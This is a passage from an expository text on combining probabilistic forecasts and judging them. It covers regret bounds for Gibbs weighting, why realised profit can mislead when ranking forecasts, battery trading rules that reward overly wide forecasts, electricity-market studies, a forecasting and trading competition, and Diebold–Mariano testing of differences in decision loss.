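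The weights follow the Gibbs update without discounting, with $\tau=0.1$. The loss is the squared error divided by the existing forecaster's average squared error on earlier data, so the same $\tau$ works for every series. The update uses only completed outcomes, so it lags by 96 steps when forecasts cover the next 96 steps. This delay can reduce accuracy at the start. In a two-forecast version tested on exchange rates, starting from equal weights made the combination 5.8% worse than the existing forecaster. Kim and colleagues removed this shortfall by first running the update on earlier data and starting from the resulting weights.

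They tested the method on seven data sets with four existing forecasters each, which gave 28 cases.

| Method | Average change in squared error | Cases improved | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all three forecasts | −1.5% | 24 | +9.1% |
| Fixed correction alone | −2.2% | 28 | −0.1% |
| Downside-controlled combination | −4.0% | 25 | +0.15% |

Equal weights did badly in the worst case because the adaptive correction, which raised squared error by 65% on its own, had a third of the weight. For electricity demand in seven European zones, the downside-controlled combination improved the forecasts in every zone, whereas equal weights improved them in only four. The fixed correction was even safer on the 28 cases, but it made the forecasts worse in three of the electricity zones.

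These worst cases were measured in tests. The theory guarantees only that the total loss exceeds that of the best of the three forecasts by at most an amount that grows with $\sqrt T$. The tests also used squared error, and the benchmark was the existing forecaster, not the simple average.

To protect against losing to equal weights, a manager can add the equally weighted pool to the list of models, much as Qian and colleagues recommend. If this pool starts with weight $\pi_0$ and the decision loss always lies between 0 and $B$, the earlier proof gives

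$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_jw_{t,j}\,\ell_{t,j}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,\text{equal}}\ \le\ \frac{\log(1/\pi_0)}{\tau}+\frac{\tau B^2T}{8},$$

where $\ell_{t,j}$ is the decision loss of model $j$ in period $t$. With 15 models and the equally weighted pool all starting at 1/16, the manager booking delivery vans could lose up to about £24 a week to equal weights over 100 weeks, if $\tau$ is set to minimise the bound. Starting the pool at one half instead cuts this to about £12. That is still a fifth of the £60 cost of a van, so over a period this short the bound protects only against large losses.

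## Is realised profit a reliable way to judge a combination?

A manager can use past profits or costs to fit a combination's weights, as many of the methods so far do, or to compare combinations, however their weights were set. Profit can work well for fitting and still be a poor guide for comparison. Fitted weights only need to lead to good actions, whereas a comparison should indicate which combination will do better next year, perhaps after prices or equipment have changed.

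The argument for judging a combination by profit starts from Murphy's 1993 distinction, repeated in *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), between a forecast's quality, which error measures capture, and its value, the benefit to the people who use it. An improvement in quality that changes no action has no value. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) also points out that profit provides a common measure for comparing forecasts fitted to different loss functions.

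Batteries are the usual test case. The owner buys power in cheap hours and sells it in expensive ones, so a forecast that is €50 too high in every hour leads to the same trades as a perfect one. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026) measured how well forecasts ordered the prices in six years of German and Swiss data, using Kendall's rank correlation (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order). Once this correlation reached about 0.85 to 0.95, revenue was close to what perfect foresight would earn, and reducing forecast errors further added little.

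### Different forecasts, same profit

This insensitivity also makes profit a weak test. Decision losses are usually not strictly proper, so very different forecasts can score the same. Suppose the forecast prices for four successive hours are €20, €60, €40 and €80, and the actual prices are €20, €30, €70 and €80. A battery operator who can buy and sell one unit a day buys in hour 1, sells in hour 4 and earns €60, the same as with a perfect forecast.

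Suppose the owner installs a battery that holds two units and can trade one unit an hour. The owner should buy in the first two hours and sell in the last two, for a profit of €100. Using this forecast, the owner instead buys in hours 1 and 3, sells in hours 2 and 4, and earns €20. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, warn that a forecast with a flawless record for one battery can do very badly for another.

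### How long does it take to see a difference?

Profit is also noisy. For the earlier shop with a critical ratio of 0.95, using model A to set the order costs 17.5 a week more on average than using model B. Yet A's order costs less in 81% of weeks, because it is smaller and so saves money whenever demand is below about 118 units.

The weekly difference in cost has a standard deviation of about 113. If weeks are independent, the manager needs about 160 of them for an even chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The log score can separate the two models in only about 40 weeks, because it depends less on a few surges in demand. But it ranks B first for every shop, including those where A is cheaper.

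### A trading rule that rewards the wrong forecast

The ranking also depends on the rule that turns forecasts into actions. One popular rule for batteries uses the median forecast to pick the cheapest and most expensive hours of the next day. The battery then buys in the cheapest hour only if the price is below a high quantile of that hour's forecast, and sells in the most expensive hour only if the price is above a low quantile of that hour's forecast.

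Suppose the price in the cheap hour is N(50, 10²), the price in the expensive hour is N(100, 10²), and the two are independent. The trader uses the 80% and 20% quantiles as limits, and either both orders go through or neither does. The table ignores energy losses and compares the true forecast with one that has the right means but twice the standard deviation.

| | True forecast | Forecast that is too wide |
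|---|---|---|
| Expected CRPS for each price (lower is better) | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Highest buying price | €58.4 | €66.8 |
| Lowest selling price | €91.6 | €83.2 |
| Chance that the trade goes through | 64% | 91% |
| Average profit when it does | €57.0 | €52.0 |
| **Expected profit per day** | **€36.5** | **€47.3** |

The worse forecast earns 30% more. The trade is almost always profitable, but under the true forecast the rule excludes it on about a third of days. Trading without limits would earn €50. The direction of the bias depends on the market. In a market with mean prices of 90 and 100 and true standard deviations of 20, the true forecast earns €15.4 and a forecast twice as wide earns €12.8.

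The earlier proof that a decision's cost is a proper score assumes that the decision-maker takes the best action under the forecast. This rule does not, so its profit is not a proper score. Hirsch and Ziel make this argument in general form and list seven studies that use the rule. They add that the rule ignores the links between hours. If prices rise and fall together, buying in one hour and selling in another is less risky, but the two orders are less likely to go through on the same day. In the example, the chance that both go through under the true forecast falls from 64% to 60% if the two prices move in lockstep.

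This casts doubt on a result from Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*. Each day they traded on whichever of nine models had scored best over the previous 30 days, and they compared several scores for making that choice. Profit per megawatt-hour was highest when they chose the model whose limits had most often contained the prices in the two traded hours. But that measure only counts the days on which both orders would have gone through, so a forecast with extremely wide limits would get a perfect score.

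### Seven models on the German market

Hirsch and Ziel also tested a better rule, which optimises the trades under a joint forecast of all 24 hourly prices. They applied it to a 10 MWh battery in Germany's day-ahead auction from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023. The rule maximised either expected profit or the average result in the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of cases.

When the goal was expected profit, the most accurate model, a regression that forecast the whole price distribution, also earned the most. Its average CRPS was 10.8. When the goal was profit in the worst 25% or 10% of cases, a simpler regression with a CRPS of 13.5 earned more, but it badly underestimated risk. Results fell below the level to which it gave a 10% chance of a shortfall on about 32% of days, compared with 16% to 19% for the most accurate model. A cautious owner who looked only at total profit would have chosen the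 simpler model and taken far more risk than intended.

Risk-adjusted profit could also be misleading. A forecast made of randomly chosen past prices had by far the worst CRPS, at 56.3, but its Sharpe ratios were surprisingly high because it led to very cautious trading.

The results also changed when the trading rules allowed up to 24 orders a day instead of one purchase and one sale. Expected-profit trading with a one-hour battery earned exactly as much as before, but risk-averse trading earned more, especially with the random past prices and with a forecast that treated the hours as independent. The one-trade test had therefore overstated the value of modelling the links between hours.

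Hirsch and Ziel recommend reporting a proper score, a check on the quality of the decisions, and the money earned. For the check, they take the trades chosen under one model and use every model to forecast the profit from those trades. If another model forecasts it significantly better, the battery's owner has reason to distrust the decision. The check covers only the hours in which the battery trades, but a model that does well on all three measures still has much stronger support than one that only earned the most money.

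### Do more accurate weights earn more?

Nitka and Weron (2023), in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, asked this question about combinations. They built six pools of models, all containing neural networks and four also containing regression models. They combined the forecasts in each pool by averaging quantiles instead of probabilities, first with equal weights and then with weights from CRPS learning. CRPS learning updated the weights over time to minimise the CRPS and let them differ between quantiles.

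They traded a 2 MWh battery on the German market for 554 days, from June 2019 to December 2020, using the limit-order rule. The most accurate pool used CRPS learning and had a significantly better CRPS than every rival. The table compares its total profit with that of the same models under equal weights. The columns show the central range of the forecast that set the limits.

| | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
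|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit with equal weights | €12,210 | €12,225 | €12,115 | €11,922 | €10,409 |
| Profit with CRPS learning | €11,924 | €12,138 | €11,995 | €11,931 | €10,911 |
| Pools (of 6) that earned more with equal weights | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Nitka and Weron conclude that the higher profits do not justify the extra computation, which takes about 500 times as long, though still under 20 seconds. They suggest that equal weights did better at narrow ranges because they were more accurate for the lowest few percentiles, which mattered when prices fell early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

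The trading rule may offer another explanation. On the one day that Nitka and Weron illustrate, the equally weighted forecast runs from €21 to €42 and the CRPS-learning forecast from €24 to €38. If equal weights usually gave wider forecasts, more of their orders would go through at narrow ranges, where the limits are tight. They would lose this advantage at wide ranges, because the strategy also checks the worst-case income and trades more cautiously when that income looks poor. Profits follow this pattern. Equal weights earned more in 14 of the 30 comparisons, all at the three narrower ranges.

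The differences are also small. At the 60% range, equal weights earned €87 more over 554 days, which is about four days' profit. Nitka and Weron tested whether differences in CRPS were significant, but did not test differences in profit. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer either set of weights for trading. Both did well, earning more than the €8,048 from always trading in the same two hours, against a maximum of €13,587 with perfect foresight.

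Other evidence on whether accuracy increases profit is mixed. In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), the method with the lowest squared error in nearly every year and market did not earn more than its rivals. Improvements in accuracy were unrelated to improvements in profit in Germany, but the two were more closely related in the Iberian and New England markets.

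*Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal, 2026) found a clear link between larger forecast errors and lower daily profits in Germany's intraday market, where traders can keep adjusting their positions until shortly before delivery. Some of this link may reflect differences between days rather than between models, so it does not prove that the more accurate model earns more.

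### Accuracy and revenue in a live competition

*The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the 24 teams that finished the competition. Each day for three months, teams forecast the next day's output from a large British wind farm and the solar panels of East England, and decided how much power to sell in advance. They did both before the output was known, so nobody could tune the results in hindsight.

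Let $a$ be the energy sold in advance at price $\pi_D$, and $y$ the actual output. The team settles the difference at a price $\pi_S$, which its own imbalance also moves, so its revenue in each half-hour is

$$R(a,y)=a\,\pi_D+(y-a)\big[\pi_S-0.07\,(y-a)\big].$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the best sale, $a^*=y-(\pi_S-\pi_D)/0.14$, and any other sale $a$ earns $0.07\,(a-a^*)^2$ less. If the two prices are equal, selling 100 MWh more or less than output loses £700. If $\pi_S$ is £14 higher than $\pi_D$, the best sale is 100 MWh below output, so a team that forecasts output perfectly but ignores the price gap also loses £700. In *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*, Pu, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe how they used a revenue loss to guide the training of their output forecast. Their team came third in trading and fourth in forecasting.

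Accuracy and revenue were closely related. The same four teams led both rankings, but in a different order. Browell and colleagues estimate that a 1 MWh lower pinball score was associated with £180,000 more revenue (95% confidence interval £110,000 to £250,000). This may overstate the effect of accuracy, since good forecasters may also be good traders. The regression also leaves out the weakest forecasters and some outliers, including a team with a respectable score of 25.7 MWh that earned £3.1 million less than the winner.

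Trading strategy also affected profit. Three teams each gained more than £500,000 by departing from their median forecast to exploit the price gap, a gain that Browell and colleagues equate to a forecast improvement of over 10%. Selling exactly what was generated would have earned £92.0 million, only £3.2 million more than the winning team, while perfect decisions would have earned £105.2 million.

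The team that came second in trading mostly sold its median forecast. It used its own AI weather models, and Browell and colleagues suggest that its errors were less closely tied to the price gap, which depends partly on wind forecast errors across the market. This advantage would affect revenue but not a score based only on output.

### Learning a score from the decision

Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, try to combine the relevance of profit with the discipline of a proper score. They start with a standard score $S$, such as the CRPS, and stretch the scale on which it measures forecasts and outcomes:

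$$S_{\text{aligned}}(F,y)=b\,S\big(F\circ\nu^{-1},\,\nu(y)\big)+c,\qquad b>0.$$

Here $F\circ\nu^{-1}$ is the forecast distribution of $\nu(y)$. If $\nu$ rises three times as fast above 120 units as below, errors above 120 units count three times as much. With the CRPS, this is the threshold-weighted score from earlier, except that a neural network learns the weights from past forecasts, outcomes and profits. Shahroudi and colleagues prove that a score of this form stays strictly proper if $\nu$ is continuous and one-to-one over the whole range of outcomes. Unlike profit, it can therefore distinguish between forecasts that lead to the same action.

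One test of the learned score used a seafood distributor that decides how much tuna to buy each month. On two sets of test data, the average rank correlation with profit was 0.15 for the plain CRPS and 0.73 for the learned score. These correlations compare individual cases, so they do not show that the learned score would pick the better of two combinations.

The method also suits the newsvendor problem poorly, because the problem's cost depends on a quantile, while the method learns weights for fixed levels of demand. When costs are known and constant, the pinball loss already gives the right ranking. The method seems more useful for decisions such as grid scheduling, which have no simple formula and take a long time to simulate. Even then, Shahroudi and colleagues warn that the learned score may not generalise without enough representative past results.

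### Testing a difference in decision loss

A sound comparison uses actions that the decision-maker could have taken. The analyst fits the weights and chooses every setting on earlier data, then records what each action would have cost in later periods. Hirsch and colleagues, for example, chose their trading settings each day from a 30-day window and left a one-day gap before the test day, because trading for the next day opens before the current day's prices are complete. Their method earned slightly less than the best fixed settings, but nobody could have identified those settings in advance.

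The comparison should include equal weights, applied to the same models and followed by the same decision rule. Otherwise a gain from pooling the models, or from a better decision rule, can be mistaken for a gain from the weights.

The Diebold–Mariano test then checks whether the difference in average loss could be due to chance. For combinations 1 and 2, let

$$d_t=L(a_{1,t},y_t)-L(a_{2,t},y_t),\qquad \mathrm{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/T}},$$

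where $\bar d$ is the average of $d_t$ over $T$ test periods. If the differences are unrelated over time, $\hat V$ is their variance. Otherwise it also includes twice their autocovariances, which measure how differences in nearby periods move together. *Networked Spatial Effects in European Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) gives the usual justification: in large samples the average difference is approximately normal, so if the expected losses are equal, values beyond ±1.96 occur only 5% of the time.

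Suppose combination 1 costs an average of £3 a day more than combination 2 over 400 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of £50 and are unrelated to one another. The test statistic is $3/(50/\sqrt{400})=1.2$, so the gap could easily be luck. The normal approximation is poor when the two combinations usually lead to the same action and a few expensive days account for the whole difference. It helps to report how many days differ and whether the result holds without the day with the largest difference. A Sharpe ratio is not an average of daily losses, so it requires a different test, such as one that resamples the days.

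Trading costs should be included both when choosing trades and when calculating profit, because they affect which trades are worth making. Hirsch and colleagues included fees of €0.09 and battery wear of €4 per megawatt-hour in the optimisation. They also tested four battery sizes and three durations. Compared with trading without forecasts, their method raised profits by up to 42% for four-hour batteries and up to 27% for two-hour ones, but lowered them for one-hour batteries. Testing a single battery could therefore have made the method look either helpful or harmful. A shop could similarly repeat the comparison with several costs for a missed sale.

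Reporting an accuracy score alongside profit helps explain the result, provided the score measures what the decision depends on. Three versions of Hirsch and Ziel's best model had identical CRPS values because they differed only in the dependence between hours, which the CRPS does not measure. The energy score, which extends the CRPS to several outcomes at once, could distinguish them. If a combination earns more but forecasts worse, the analyst should check whether the profit came from a few lucky days or from a decision rule that rewards its errors. The combination may also forecast better in the range of outcomes that matters for the decision, in which case its advantage should reappear in new data under similar costs.
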